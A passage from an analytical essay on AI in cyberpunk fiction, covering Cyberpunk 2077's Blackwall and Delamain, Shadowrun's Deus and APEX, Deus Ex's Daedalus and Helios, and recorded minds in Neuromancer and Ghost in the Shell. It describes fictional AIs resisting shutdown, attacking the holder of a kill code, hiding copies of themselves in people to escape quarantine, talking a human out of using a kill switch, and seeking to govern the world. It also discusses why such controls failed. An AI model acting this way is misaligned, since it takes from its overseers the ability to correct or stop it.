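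The player controls V, a mercenary who is also dying, from a stolen chip. Songbird brings down the President's aircraft over Dogtown, a lawless district, as part of a bargain with the warlord there. She then offers V a cure in exchange for help. The cure is a device from an abandoned Militech project. It works only once, and Songbird hides this from V until she has almost escaped.

V has to choose between Songbird and Solomon Reed, the agent who recruited her and now wants to bring her back to Myers. V can put her on a flight to the Moon, where she hopes to get treatment, or hand her over to Reed in exchange for a cure from the government. If V sides with Reed earlier, Songbird retreats into a Militech bunker, where the AIs are taking over what is left of her. She asks V to kill her so that Myers can't use her again.

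Songbird lies to almost everyone, and people die because of her plan. But Myers ordered her to pierce the wall. Myers gets a weapon that her rivals lack, while Songbird, an employee who can't resign, suffers the damage. This arrangement is a better explanation for the continued crossings than human curiosity. If the AIs had attacked Myers's own mind whenever she gave the order, she would probably have stopped after the first time.

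In the bunker, V can obtain the means to build either a gun or a cyberdeck that uses an AI from beyond the Blackwall to kill people. Using the cyberdeck temporarily takes up some of V's computer memory, but V never suffers as Songbird does. Many players will naturally conclude that they are meant to use the Blackwall.

The tabletop rules penalize characters for a different kind of power. In *Cyberpunk RED*, most combat implants reduce a character's Humanity, and every ten points lost lower Empathy by one. A week of ordinary therapy costs 500 eurobucks and restores only part of the loss. A similar rule for the Blackwall would have made V's choices in the expansion more like Songbird's.

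### Delamain and his runaway cabs

*Cyberpunk 2077* also has a much smaller case of AIs slipping out of control. Delamain is a courteous AI that runs a taxi company of the same name and drives all its cars. Seven of the cabs have broken off contact and developed separate personalities. One has a grudge against plastic flamingos, and another is thinking of driving off an edge. Delamain hires V to bring them back.

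V persuades, chases or tricks all seven into reconnecting, which brings the divergent personalities into the company's headquarters, where they fight Delamain for control. He begs V to come to his core. V can reset the core, which erases the new personalities and restores obedient service, or destroy it, which frees the cabs but ends Delamain. With enough computer skill, V can instead merge Delamain and the divergent personalities into a new mind, which soon announces that it is leaving.

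A mercenary decides whether seven minds live, based on a few short conversations, because neither NetWatch nor a court takes any interest. Delamain, who wants them brought under control, is also an AI. He calls them a malfunction, much as Section 6's programmers did when the Puppet Master became aware of itself. He is certainly entitled to his cars, but less clearly entitled to erase the minds that have started to live in them.

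The Tachikomas of *Stand Alone Complex* also began as copies and became different from one another, but they remained loyal to the same people. Delamain's copies show that an AI running in many places can have trouble controlling even itself. Nothing isolated him from the cabs, so when V reconnected them, a problem scattered around the city became a fight for control of the whole company.

### Deus and the kill code

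*Shadowrun* combines cyberpunk with magic, so its hackers may be elves and its company directors may be dragons. SF Encyclopedia's *Shadowrun* notes that Gibson was among those who disliked the mixture. But the game's treatment of AI is fairly close to that of ordinary cyberpunk.

Shadowrun's network has crashed twice, the first time in 2029 because of a virus. The American authorities sent in a team of hackers, Echo Mirage, with a program that could sense the virus and protect their minds from it. According to *System Failure*, the program became so closely bound to the team that it became self-aware. It took the name Mirage and was the game's first AI.

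Renraku, a Japanese computer company, built the second AI, Morgan, who fell in love with an elven hacker and left. In 2058 the company recaptured her and tore her code apart to make an obedient successor to run the Renraku Arcology, a gigantic self-contained building in Seattle that housed about a hundred thousand people. To restrain the new AI, engineers conditioned it to put loyalty to Renraku above everything else and tied its code to the arcology's hardware so that it could not leave as Morgan had. The head of the company, Inazo Aneki, also added kill codes that would break up its code and shut it down so that engineers could correct whatever had gone wrong.

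The system found out about the codes. Fans often say that this discovery provoked its revolt, and *System Failure* confirms it. The book adds that the system was not yet conscious when it learned what Aneki had done, and that the betrayal made it conscious and afraid. It named itself Deus, Latin for "god", and decided that nobody would ever be able to betray or imprison it again. WizKids published this explanation about seven years after the adventure in which Deus seizes the building, but it appears in a part of the book addressed to gamemasters, so it is more reliable than the gossip of the game's characters.

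The system had learned that Renraku was never wrong. If it really believed this, it should have accepted that Renraku was also right to keep a way of killing it. Its makers seem instead to have made it devoted more in the way a child is, so that it expected to be trusted in return. If so, keeping the codes secret caused much of the damage. An AI that had known about them from the start might not have felt betrayed, although it could still have wanted to get rid of them.

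### How Deus got out

In December 2059 the arcology sealed itself. Inside, Deus was experimenting on the residents. The blurb for Catalyst Game Labs' *Renraku Arcology* casts players as outsiders who know only that the doors are shut, the network is dead and the army has surrounded the site.

Aneki's codes were still the obvious answer, but they were in his head. According to Shadowrun Wiki's *Inazo Aneki*, Deus attacked him through the network in February 2060 and tried to win him over by force. His defences cut the attack short, but it left him with brain damage, and Renraku sent him to monks in Tibet, hoping they could heal his mind. In May 2061 his allies brought him to the arcology to use the codes. He died in Seattle that month.

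The army and its allies eventually freed the building. According to the rulebook *Shadowrun, Fourth Edition*, they had prepared a trap for Deus, but he had already divided himself up and stored the pieces in the heads of many of his victims. When the rescuers led these people out, they also brought Deus out of the building his makers had tied him to.

The carriers spent the next few years putting Deus back together, mostly without understanding what they were doing. He was complete on 31 October 2064, and 1,342 people around the world fell into comas while connected to the network. Two days later he took over the computers of the East Coast Stock Exchange in Boston. The exchange had installed unusually powerful machines for a huge company's initial public offering, and Deus wanted to use them to rewrite his code. Mirage and what remained of Morgan, now called Megaera, attacked him. While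 they fought, one of Deus's followers released a worm that an apocalyptic cult had helped to prepare, and the whole network crashed.

An act of sabotage eventually stopped him, but it also did enormous harm to everyone else. Renraku's safeguards played no part in stopping him.

### Another switch, and a place in law

The computer game *Shadowrun: Dragonfall* (2014) also features a kill switch. After an AI called APEX kills the leader of the player's team in Berlin, the team traces it to an underground laboratory that belonged to another megacorporation and vanished from the records eighteen years earlier. The laboratory contains the switch that can deactivate APEX. According to GameBanshee's walkthrough, the team's informant is sure that APEX let her find the laboratory and that the team is there at its invitation.

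APEX wants its freedom but needs someone there to release it, as Wintermute needed people to open doors. The player can use the switch or release APEX. APEX knows about the switch and can't remove it, so it tries to persuade the player not to use it. This weakness is more realistic than Deus's sudden awakening, because the switch works only if a person decides to use it, and APEX may talk that person out of it.

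Later *Shadowrun* books also give some AIs a place in society. Players can play as an AI, and some AIs hold a System Identification Number, which marks its owner as a legal person. The largest companies are sovereign on their own land and have their own citizens. A company can therefore make an AI a citizen because it finds the AI useful, without any parliamentary debate. This status looks better than Wintermute's limited citizenship, but the company may well withdraw it if its business interests change.

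### A wall or a kill code

Aneki's kill code could work only if Deus didn't know about it or couldn't act on the knowledge, Aneki stayed alive and sane, and Deus was where the code could reach him. All three conditions failed within about two years. Keeping the code in one man's memory was an especially poor decision, because it gave Deus a single person to attack.

Renraku could have fixed some of these faults by giving several people the code and telling the AI about it. The motive to disable the code is harder to remove. Omohundro's argument applies here as it did to Wintermute, since an AI that is switched off can't achieve its goals. But *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley, shows mathematically that a machine has a reason to leave its switch alone if it is unsure what people want and believes that a person would press the switch only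 for good cause. Renraku instead taught its AI to be certain and then gave it grounds to doubt its owner's intentions.

The Blackwall still holds most of the AIs back in 2077, even though they know it is there. It also leaves them alive, which matters if some of them are copies of murdered people. Its weakness is that ambitious people keep making holes in it to reach the weapons, lost data and possible allies on the other side.

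Deus was under quarantine as well as subject to a kill code. Renraku had bound it to the arcology, and the army had closed off the site. The quarantine also failed, through necessity rather than greed. The soldiers had to let the residents out, and could not have known what some of them were carrying. They might have held all the survivors for examination, but that would have meant imprisoning thousands of people who had already been hostages for more than a year.

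Greed might be easier to deal with than mercy, since a strong enough police force could punish a president who orders a breach. But NetWatch is badly placed to do this, because the customers who pay for the wall include the kind of people who most want to send someone through it. Pondsmith and colleagues write that NetWatch has received most of its money from governments, megacorporations and similar bodies, and Wallace describes it as a provider of security to corporations.

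## Daedalus, Icarus and Helios in Deus Ex

In *Deus Ex* (2000), a computer game by the Texan studio Ion Storm Austin, powerful people put a dangerous AI into the network to read everybody's messages, whereas NetWatch in the *Cyberpunk* games tries to keep such AIs out. The game is set in 2052, during a plague called the Gray Death. The player controls JC Denton, an agent with microscopic machines in his body who works for UNATCO, the United Nations' anti-terrorist force. He discovers that UNATCO serves Majestic 12, a secret group led by the billionaire Bob Page, and that the group is behind the plague.

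### How Daedalus came to fight its masters

Daedalus is the AI that watches the network. Its designer, Morgan Everett, leads the Illuminati, an older secret society, and Page was once his protégé. According to the fan-written Deus Ex Wiki, which quotes the game's dialogue at length, Daedalus replaced an earlier surveillance system, Echelon III, and was meant to pick out subversive content from terabytes of intercepted messages. A small piece of its code runs on every communication device on the planet, and it has become Majestic 12's main source of intelligence, though the rumour on hackers' message boards is that the project failed and wasted a lot of public money.

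Daedalus works for years without trouble, then turns on Majestic 12. The process has four parts:

- The goal is to find terrorist organisations and act against them.
- The data are the world's messages, presumably including Majestic 12's own.
- Daedalus classifies Majestic 12 as a terrorist group, alongside the National Secessionist Forces (NSF), an American militia, and Silhouette, a French resistance group.
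- As a result, it shuts UNATCO out of the surveillance system, helps Denton escape from a Majestic 12 cell and directs him against the group's plague laboratory in Hong Kong.

When Denton asks Everett whether Daedalus rebelled, Everett says it was "more of a pattern-matching error". It is hard to see what the error was, because any reasonable definition of terrorism covers what Majestic 12 does. The group uses a disease to frighten people into submission. It also scores individuals for suspicious thinking, much as the Sibyl System does. In a document reproduced on the fan page *Deus Ex*, it orders agents to smear people who score 85 percent or more and, if necessary, to kill them in a way that implicates other organisations.

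Majestic 12 wanted Daedalus to find its enemies, but the program was made to find terrorists. For years this made no practical difference, because Majestic 12 had great influence over who counted as a terrorist. It therefore couldn't predict from those years of good service how Daedalus would classify Majestic 12 itself. It could have added an exception for itself, but Daedalus would then have needed a list of the group's members and front companies, which a secret society has good reason to keep out of a program that runs on every telephone.

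Deus Ex Wiki explains this slightly differently, suggesting that Daedalus learned a corrupted definition of terrorism because the authorities had called so many groups terrorist merely for resisting, and that nobody had given it an override. The missing override would explain why Majestic 12 couldn't correct the mistake. The corrupted definition is less convincing, because a machine that had learned to equate terrorism with resistance should have left the people in power alone.

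Everett's account has a gap too, because it doesn't explain why Daedalus helps Denton, whom the authorities also list as a terrorist with ties to the NSF and Silhouette. Denton raises a similar problem when he asks whether Daedalus has put the Illuminati on its list as well. Everett, who is about to ally with Daedalus without knowing how it classifies him, replies only that its opposition to Majestic 12 is what matters.

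The game also contains a real classification error. In Paris, a military robot with a database of wanted people mistakes three friends on their way home from a café for terrorists and shoots them. A soldier runs to the control station to shut it down, but the robot keeps trying to fire after its ammunition has run out. The police chief defends the robots at a news conference. A better camera might have prevented the shooting, but it would not have helped Majestic 12, because Daedalus had identified its target correctly.

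In an internal design document, Daedalus becomes self-aware by accident, sees how much people are suffering, learns that the Gray Death is man-made and goes looking for a cure. In the released game, it instead turns on its owners because they happen to meet a definition. This change makes Daedalus less noble but much more useful as an example, since it can rebel without caring about anyone.

### Icarus and the merger

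Page responds with Icarus, a modified copy of Daedalus that is supposed to be easier to control. Icarus gradually takes over Daedalus's systems and restores UNATCO's surveillance. Everett wants Daedalus to fight back, but its core program was built almost entirely for collecting data, so he and the hacker Alex Jacobson add functions for wiping memory and stopping other programs. Daedalus also needs access to the American military network. Scientists who have broken with Page can provide it from an air base in California. When Denton makes the connection, the two merge into a new AI called Helios.

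Everett did not intend this, but Page may have. He boasts that he had been listening to Daedalus all along through the Aquinas Protocol, the communications standard his company supplies, and was "waiting". Sam Carter, a former colleague of Denton's, suspects that Page does not have complete control if parts of Daedalus are still active.

Carter is right. Page plans to merge his mind with Helios and rule through it, but Helios prefers Denton. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, this is because Helios's purpose is to administer the world efficiently, and a self-obsessed ruler would obstruct that. If so, Page has repeated the mistake he made with Daedalus. He wanted an AI that could run the world well and assumed it would want him in charge.

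### Morpheus on the wish to be watched

Morpheus, the prototype for Daedalus, sits in a locked room in Everett's house, and players can finish the game without meeting it. Everett uses it as a party trick, inviting guests to ask what it knows about them. He has cut it off from the network, except for some one-way channels that bring in data. His notebook records that Morpheus has been moody. Although he keeps it locked up, he also writes that he is reluctant to run a full set of tests because it may be aware enough to find them "unpleasant".

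When Denton talks to Morpheus, it offers a theory of religion and government. Using the lines that Deus Ex Wiki records, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want others to observe, understand and judge them. Without this wish, groups would not hold together and there would be no civilisation.
2. Gods once satisfied the wish, and later fame did.
3. Machines can now observe everyone all the time, as people imagined that gods did.
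4. People always worship something, so they will worship these machines.

Morpheus says that God "was a dream of good government" and predicts that people will soon make their God with their own hands. Denton objects that surveillance may inspire fear and obedience but not reverence. Morpheus answers that gods were mainly a matter of observation, judgment and punishment, and that other feelings about them were secondary.

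The first step has some truth in it, since many people do want an audience. Sheldon Pacotti, the game's lead writer, told Vice that he had expected life to become more public, but was completely surprised by how eager governments, companies and ordinary social media users were to collect and share personal data.

People who want an audience usually want to choose what it sees, and they hope it will like them. Daedalus watches in secret, so it can't satisfy anyone's wish to be seen. Morpheus gives no evidence for its claim that love, mercy and hope are secondary in religion. People who want to be judged also normally want to be judged fairly, with a chance to reply, which the people on Majestic 12's list never get. Morpheus may be right that many people would accept a machine that watches and judges them, but their acceptance would not make it govern well. Morpheus is also hardly neutral,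 since Everett built it to collect personal data.

### Three plans for the world

In the last level, under the Area 51 base in Nevada, three advisers each urge Denton to stop Page by a different method. PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision* sets out their arguments.

Tracer Tong, a scientist from Hong Kong, wants Denton to blow up the base, which is the hub of all electronic communication. The explosion would end the surveillance and destroy both Page and Helios. Tong argues that as long as technology has a global reach, somebody will control the world with it, and that people would be better off in city-states whose governments they can understand. Denton says the plan sounds like overkill. Tong admits it would bring a dark age. It would also come during a plague, when doctors most need to share information.

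Everett wants Denton to kill Page, spare the machinery and help the Illuminati rule in secret, in what he calls "a compassionate conspiracy". Humans would stay in control, the network would survive, and no single person would hold all the power. But nobody elected the Illuminati, and Everett trained Page. Everett also keeps an old colleague alive in cold storage with false promises of a cure, which gives the player reason to doubt his compassion.

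Helios wants to merge with Denton and govern openly. In the essay *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, nulltheorem reconstructs an earlier argument between them. Helios says people invented democratic checks and balances because they knew how unfit they were to govern themselves, and that it is simply a more advanced system for the same purpose. Denton answers that the struggle between people who disagree has value in itself. Helios has abilities that no human ruler has, and it has already ordered the Hong Kong police to remove roadblocks. It says it lacks human understanding, which Denton would supply.

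Helios is right about why people invented checks and balances but draws the wrong conclusion. If no ruler is fit to govern unchecked, a new ruler needs checks too, and nobody would be able to overrule Helios. Merging with Denton doesn't solve the problem, because Denton is a government assassin whom nobody chose. nulltheorem is more hopeful and regards Denton's willingness to argue as exactly what Helios needs. On this reading, it matters that Helios waits for him to agree instead of forcing him. But Helios needs his cooperation, so its patience is weak evidence that it would respect people it doesn't need.

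Each ending closes with a quotation. Tong's ending quotes the poet Kahlil Gibran on kneeling only to truth, and Helios's uses Voltaire's remark that if God did not exist, people would have to invent him. The Illuminati ending uses Satan's line about reigning in hell, from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*.

### Helios's plan in Invisible War

The sequel, *Deus Ex: Invisible War* (2003), combines the first game's endings. According to the official guide, as quoted on Deus Ex Wiki, Denton destroyed the communications network, merged with Helios and meant to rebuild society with the Illuminati. But the merger went wrong and left him in something like a coma. Harvey Smith, lead designer of the first game and director of the second, thought the combination was more interesting than any single ending.

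The loss of communications under Tong's plan leads to a disaster called the Collapse, after which corporations protect the rich in enclaves while the poor live in slums outside. The Illuminati survive and secretly run the two main rival organisations, so that people take sides and don't ask who is behind both.

Denton and Helios, now one being, plan to spread microscopic machines that will let everyone's body accept modifications like Denton's. A shared consciousness will then connect everyone and, in theory, make them equal. This partly answers the objection that Helios would rule the world by one man's values, since it could now consult everybody's. However, people would find it hard to keep a thought private or organise against the system. PC Gamer writes that the society in the ending where the plan succeeds seems perfect and has no drawbacks, and takes this as a sign that the developers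 approve of the plan.

One character, Chad Dumier, insists that Helios erased Denton long ago and only uses his brain as a processor. According to TV Tropes, Dumier is wrong, but a player working towards the Helios ending can't reach the dialogue that proves it. That player therefore has to hand the world to Helios without knowing whether Denton still exists.

### The developers and the players

Warren Spector, the director of *Deus Ex*, got some of his ideas about storytelling from a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* run by Bruce Sterling, the editor of *Mirrorshades*. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Warren Spector on Deus Ex, 20 years on*, he says books and films tell the audience what their makers think, but a game can let players decide for themselves. He still held this view on the 25th anniversary of *Deus Ex*. "What I think is the right future for humanity is irrelevant," he says in PC Gamer's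 *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement*. The reporter, Joshua Wolens, replies that a team's politics will show in the choices it allows.

Wolens is right, and Spector's colleagues were more openly political than he was. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Deus Ex at 20* (2020), Pacotti calls himself "a very political writer", and Smith describes the project as his political awakening. The endings are revealing too, because none lets the player publish the evidence against Page, put the network under public control and hold an election to decide who should rule. Spector wanted a fourth ending, which the team dropped for lack of time, but in it Denton would have sided with Page. The lack of a democratic option may have been deliberate. Dodds, who interviewed Austin Grossman, one of the writers, reports in *Brain implants, dark conspiracies, and digital gods* (2022) that the endings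 were supposed to make players uncomfortable and lead them to question their own beliefs.

Players give thoughtful reasons for their choices. At PC Gamer, Tony Ellis chose the Illuminati because he wanted humans, despite their flaws, to control their own destiny. His colleague Tom Francis chose Helios, reasoning that a dictator can fail only by being stupid or evil, that Helios isn't stupid and that he himself isn't evil. In a 2008 forum thread, a player called worldwideweird preferred Tong, partly because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator and partly to free Denton from the voices in his head.

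These choices are poor evidence of what the same people would want in reality. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?*, a critic who had picked Tong's dark age at 22 picks Helios fifteen years later. He considers a truly benevolent dictatorship impossible, but since the game is a fantasy, he decides to "let that be a thing that worked out". Other players may choose for practical reasons. Each ending requires different tasks, and Game Developer points out that the merger may let a player win without directly harming anyone, which might be reason enough for someone who has avoided killing for thirty hours.

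The endings are even weaker evidence of whether an AI would govern well. The first game stops at the merger, before Helios has to settle any disputes, and Helios succeeds in the sequel because the writers decided it would. None of the writers claims to have foreseen real AI. In *Predicting the future. Not*, Spector (2020) says that the team "just got 'lucky'" with its apparent predictions, having based everything on something real or something people believed. In 2024 he told PC Gamer that AI was one of the subjects in the air at the time.

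Pacotti did not expect real AI to resemble the characters he wrote. In the Vice interview, from before 2016, he guessed that an autonomous, self-motivated machine would arrive only after 2052, which already looks too cautious. His prediction that AI would enter daily life slowly, through useful but dull improvements, and gradually take over decisions has held up better. He gave the example of people who blame the GPS for a wrong turn. If he is right, nobody will face a choice like Denton's, because people will have handed most decisions to AI before anyone asks them to choose.

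## Recorded and hacked human minds as tools

Companies and agencies in cyberpunk turn human minds, as well as artificial ones, into tools. They record a mind while its owner is alive, extract a copy by killing the owner, or leave the mind in its living brain and rewrite it. Most of these minds take orders, though the brains inside the Sibyl System in *Psycho-Pass* hold power.

### Recording: the Dixie Flatline

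McCoy Pauley, the hacker called the Dixie Flatline, died of heart failure before *Neuromancer* begins. The media company Sense/Net had paid him a fortune to let it record his mind. This surprises Case, who thought Pauley would never agree to it. Sense/Net keeps the recording, which the novel calls a construct, in the same vault as its new programmes for the autumn season. Case and Molly steal the construct but leave the programmes, which would have made them rich.

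The construct is in read-only memory (ROM), which a computer can read but not change. In Gibson's novel, it first recognises Case as a quick student from Miami, but after he disconnects and reconnects it, it has no idea who he is. Case then links it to his computer's memory, which lets it keep new memories, but its personality stays as it was when it was recorded. It tells him "It's my nature" when he complains that it repeats itself.

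Pauley agreed to the recording, though his contract with Sense/Net presumably didn't cover working for thieves. The construct itself hasn't agreed to anything. When Case asks if it is willing to help him break into a database in London, it replies, "You gonna tell me I got a choice, boy?"

The Flatline is a superb tool. It moves through the matrix so fast that Case winces with envy, and it works out for itself that the job is to free an AI. But it doesn't want to exist. When Case asks how being dead feels, it says that it doesn't feel, and that it's bothered that nothing bothers it. It tells him about a fellow prisoner in Siberia who lost a thumb to frostbite and lay awake because the missing thumb itched. Then it asks Case to "erase this goddam thing" once the job is over.

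Rucker admires this as an original answer to the old question of what it would feel like to be a computer simulation. Coane (2006) asks in *Immortal ROMs* whether Pauley's emotions were lost in the recording. The story about the thumb suggests that they were, and that the construct can tell something is missing. It apparently gets its wish to be erased, although Case later hears its unpleasant laugh somewhere in the matrix.

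### Recordings that can change

Neuromancer, the AI in Rio, keeps a different kind of copy, of Case's murdered girlfriend, Linda Lee, who lives in a bunker on its simulated beach. Taciuch calls her a RAM construct, after the kind of memory that a computer can rewrite, and points out that Neuromancer can't stop her from running off into the water. Neuromancer can see through her eyes, but it tells Case, in a passage that LitCharts' *Chapter 23* discusses, that this doesn't let it read her thoughts.

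Linda Lee can learn and surprise her keeper, Neuromancer, whereas the Flatline rarely learns or surprises anyone. But she has no say in what happens to her. Neuromancer controls the whole world she lives in and uses her as bait for Case, who leaves without proving that she is unreal. A copy of Case, apparently made without his consent, later joins her in the matrix.

The Finn does better than either of them, since no company seems to own him and he doesn't ask anyone to switch him off. By *Mona Lisa Overdrive* he too has died, and his construct sits inside an armoured shrine in an alley. SuperSummary's *Mona Lisa Overdrive* recounts how Molly, now calling herself Sally, brings a gangster's daughter named Kumiko there, and the Finn tells them that 3Jane is behind a blackmail scheme. He dealt in information when he was alive and still does, apparently working for himself.

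Kumiko's father keeps the recorded minds of four dead executives in black lacquered cubes at home and consults them. He tells her they are not conscious and only answer roughly as the men would have. But he kneels in front of them, and when she asks whether they are souls, he says no and adds that the distinction is subtle.

### Extraction: Soulkiller

Alt Cunningham, a programmer in the *Cyberpunk* games, wrote Soulkiller, which copies a hacker's mind through the neural link and destroys the original. The games call the copy an engram. The Arasaka corporation wanted a version that could roam the network by itself and attack its enemies. According to Gamepressure, Arasaka had Alt kidnapped and forced her to work on the program. Soulkiller still couldn't move around on its own, and she ended up stuck on the server with it. In the tabletop game, her body is already dead when her boyfriend,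 the rock singer Johnny Silverhand, arrives, according to EIP Gaming's *New Johnny Silverhand Details Revealed in Latest Night City Wire*.

An extracted mind keeps its own motives, a problem that Pauley's recording mostly avoids. According to *Soulkiller*, a fan's summary of the rules, an engram has all the memories its original had at the moment of capture and desperately wants freedom, revenge or a new body. A company that steals an enemy's skills this way also gets the enemy's grudges, and the engram can go on learning and planning. Alt has decades to do so behind the Blackwall. SF Encyclopedia's *Cyberpunk 2077* notes that most routes through the game end with a raid that puts her into Arasaka's systems. Once inside, she kills every employee near Mikoshi, the vault where the company stores its engrams.

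Silverhand never consented either. He died in Arasaka's custody while the company was copying his mind. More than fifty years later, V, the mercenary the player controls, steals the chip that holds his engram and puts it in V's own head for safekeeping. A criminal then shoots V. Microscopic machines from the chip repair V's brain but then begin rewriting it as Silverhand's. V has a few weeks to live and can't remove the chip.

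The chip is working as Arasaka designed it, but in a body it wasn't meant for. The company wants to give dead customers a second life, and in one ending its longtime head, Saburo Arasaka, returns in his son's body. Silverhand is also a victim of this product. The chip is killing V by letting his mind take over V's brain, but he didn't choose this, and for much of the game he wants to help V stop it.

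### Alteration: Corto and Armitage

Colonel Willis Corto still has his own brain in *Neuromancer*, but Armitage, the personality that Wintermute built on top of him, is using it.

Other people had already remade Corto once. After the failed raid on the Soviet computer centre, he lay in a military hospital in Utah, blind, without legs and missing most of his jaw. A congressional aide offered him new eyes and legs if he would testify at televised hearings. Corto said he would rather testify as he was, but the aide told him that voters needed something better to look at. His rehearsed testimony was mostly invented, and it saved the careers of three officers who had suppressed reports of the weapons that destroyed his team. When Corto understood this, he killed the aide. Case learns all of this from a file that Wintermute later says it compiled itself, so the story has no independent source.

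Corto could no longer consent when Wintermute found him, and Wintermute describes Armitage, the persona it built from him, as "not quite a personality". Armitage carries out orders but shows no sign of learning from what happens to him. Cyberartsweb's *Two bits or not two bits* includes a discussion question about whether Pauley is more or less alive than Armitage. Pauley is dead, but his construct seems the more alive of the two, since it makes jokes, complains and knows what it is.

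Armitage breaks down because Wintermute could cover Corto's mind but not remove it. Taciuch highlights Case's question about where Corto had been while Armitage was in control. If Corto was unconscious, Wintermute took only time that he was barely using, but if he was aware and unable to move or speak, it had kept him in a state much worse than prison.

### Alteration: ghost hacking

The refuse collector in the 1995 film of *Ghost in the Shell* doesn't notice that his memories are false. He thinks his wife wants a divorce, and that he is hacking into her mind to find out why. He works from public terminals along his route, using a program he got from a man in a bar, but the program is attacking the foreign minister's interpreter. After his arrest, the police tell him that he has no wife and lives alone. The photograph he has been showing a workmate as a picture of his daughter shows only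 himself.

The man from the bar, who doesn't know his own name, is another victim. The Puppet Master has put two people between itself and the crime, and neither can betray it because neither knows it exists. It doesn't need to pay the refuse collector or threaten him, as Wintermute threatens Case. He can learn and make decisions like anyone else, but he bases all his decisions on a false past. His only failure is that the police catch him, which does the hacker little harm. He still misses his daughter even though he knows she never existed, and the damage is probably permanent because the police can't promise to remove the false memories safely.

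In the sequel, *Ghost in the Shell 2: Innocence* (2004), a company called Locus Solus makes robot companions for men, and some of the robots start killing their owners. Batou discovers that gangsters have been supplying the company with kidnapped girls. Locus Solus copies the girls' ghosts into the robots to make them more lifelike, an illegal process because it gradually destroys the original. The copying is closer to Soulkiller than to the false family, except that the customers are buying the appearance of a soul and have no use for the girls' skills.

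The dolls attack people because a company inspector tampered with them to bring in the police. When Batou finds one of the girls alive, he angrily asks whether she had thought about the victims, including the dolls. She cries that she didn't want to become a doll. Kusanagi remarks that if the dolls had voices, they would have screamed that they didn't want to become human.

### Is a copy the person?

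In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known argument that a good enough copy of a person is that person. He holds that a person is a pattern and a process, regardless of the material that carries them. Our bodies replace most of their atoms over the years, yet we think of ourselves as surviving. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain one thin layer at a time and simulates each layer on a computer. The patient stays awake and can switch between the real layer and the simulated one to check that they feel the same. The surgeon then discards the real layer and moves on to the next. At the end, the skull is empty and the patient is running on the computer. Anyone who says the patient has died should be able to say when, but losing any single layer doesn't seem to be enough to kill them.

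The opposite view is that a copy is a record that happens to behave like somebody. *Techno-Prosthetic Romantic Futurism*, an essay on Romantic writing, compares the Flatline to a dead author, who lives again when a reader opens the book and is otherwise just data. The main difficulty with this comparison is that the Flatline answers questions nobody put to Pauley, while a book has the same words for every reader. The Flatline itself says that it feels sentient but is "really just a bunch of ROM".

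The Flatline's poor memory is a weak reason to consider it a record rather than a person. Duke University's *Neuromancer life and identity* (2013), a student post, notes that some people have similar limits after a serious injury. Henry Molaison, an American, could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, but his doctors did not conclude that he had stopped being a person. The post goes too far in saying that the Flatline can't have new ideas, since the construct comes up with several during the burglary.

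In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who trained as a chemist, attacks Moravec's starting point. She writes that the book began with "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She argues that information always exists in some physical form. In the 1940s, engineers such as Claude Shannon defined it without regard to its meaning or medium because this made signals easy to measure. Later thinkers mistook this convenient definition for a discovery about the world and concluded that a mind could leave its body as a message leaves a telegraph office. Hayles thinks they were badly wrong about people, because human thought grows out of having a body and living in a particular place.

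She counts *Neuromancer* among the offenders because Case loves the "bodiless exultation of cyberspace" and calls the body meat. Brians, in *William Gibson*, similarly suggests that the name Case fits a man who treats his body as a computer's casing. But parts of the novel cast doubt on Case's view. Pauley had a surplus Russian heart from a prison camp and refused to replace it, saying he needed its beat for his sense of timing, and it killed him. On the beach with Linda, Case realises that his feelings for her belong to the flesh that hackers mock.

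Neither passage settles the matter in Hayles's favour. The construct has excellent timing even though it has no heart, and Case is inside a simulation when he has his insight about the flesh.

Defenders of the pattern view can also accept much of what she says. They claim only that the same pattern could run in more than one medium, not that it needs none, and even the Flatline needs a cassette and a computer. If hormones and a heartbeat are part of how a person thinks, then a good recording has to include them, and a construct that nothing bothers may be a recording that left too much out. This is a fair reply to her claim about media, but it is less convincing against the rest of her argument, because a person's surroundings also shape how they think, and it's hard to see where such a recording could stop.

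Duplication causes the pattern view more trouble. If Sense/Net ran two copies of Pauley's recording at once, the copies would soon have different memories and couldn't both be the one man who died. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted this kind of result in *Reasons and Persons*, published the same year as *Neuromancer*. He concluded that we should care whether someone in the future has the right sort of connection to our memories, intentions and character, not whether they are the same person as us. More than one person could have that connection.

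*Cyberpunk 2077* turns this into a medical decision. Alt offers to use Soulkiller on V and then put the engram back into V's body, where it would overwrite Silverhand's. According to Cyberpunk Wiki, doing so would kill V. Parfit would probably have called the result about as good as ordinary survival, and Hayles's objection is weaker than usual because the body is the same. Players tend to feel that V has survived because they still control the same character, but they would feel the same if V had died and been replaced by a perfect replica.

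How to treat a copy of a person depends less on whether it is the original person than on whether it is anyone at all. The Flatline could be someone without being Pauley, and using it without its consent would then be wrong. Whether it is Pauley might decide who inherits Pauley's money. Case never settles either question, but he could reasonably grant the Flatline's request to be erased anyway, because if nobody is there, he loses only a useful program.

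### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Today's chatbots that imitate dead people are built from those people's words, not from recordings of their brains. In 2016 the software developer Eugenia Kuyda had a chatbot trained on thousands of text messages by her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in a road accident. Friends and relatives supplied the messages, and Mazurenko had no chance to consent. Rucker calls the Flatline a "lifebox", his term for an interactive model of a person built largely from what that person has said and written. Kuyda's chatbot fits that definition better than the Flatline does.

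Such a chatbot can pick up someone's jokes and turns of phrase, but it has no access to anything the person never put into words. Wintermute's team steals the Flatline for a skill that Pauley could hardly have written down. If the chatbot generated a request to be erased, the request would be little evidence of what the dead person would have wanted, because the underlying language model might well have learned it from stories like *Neuromancer*.

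## Merger of human and AI as an ending

Cyberpunk stories often settle the conflict between people and AIs by merging them into one mind. Several Silicon Valley founders now propose a similar merger so that people can live safely with AI smarter than humans.

### Three things called merger

Writers use the same word for three different events:

- **AI with AI.** Wintermute and Neuromancer become one mind, and no human being changes.
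- **Human with AI.** A living person and an AI combine, as Kusanagi does with the Puppet Master and JC Denton does with Helios.
- **Copying into a network.** A version of a person goes on living in a computer after the body dies, as Angie and Bobby do in the aleph. The copy may stay as separate from every AI as the original was.

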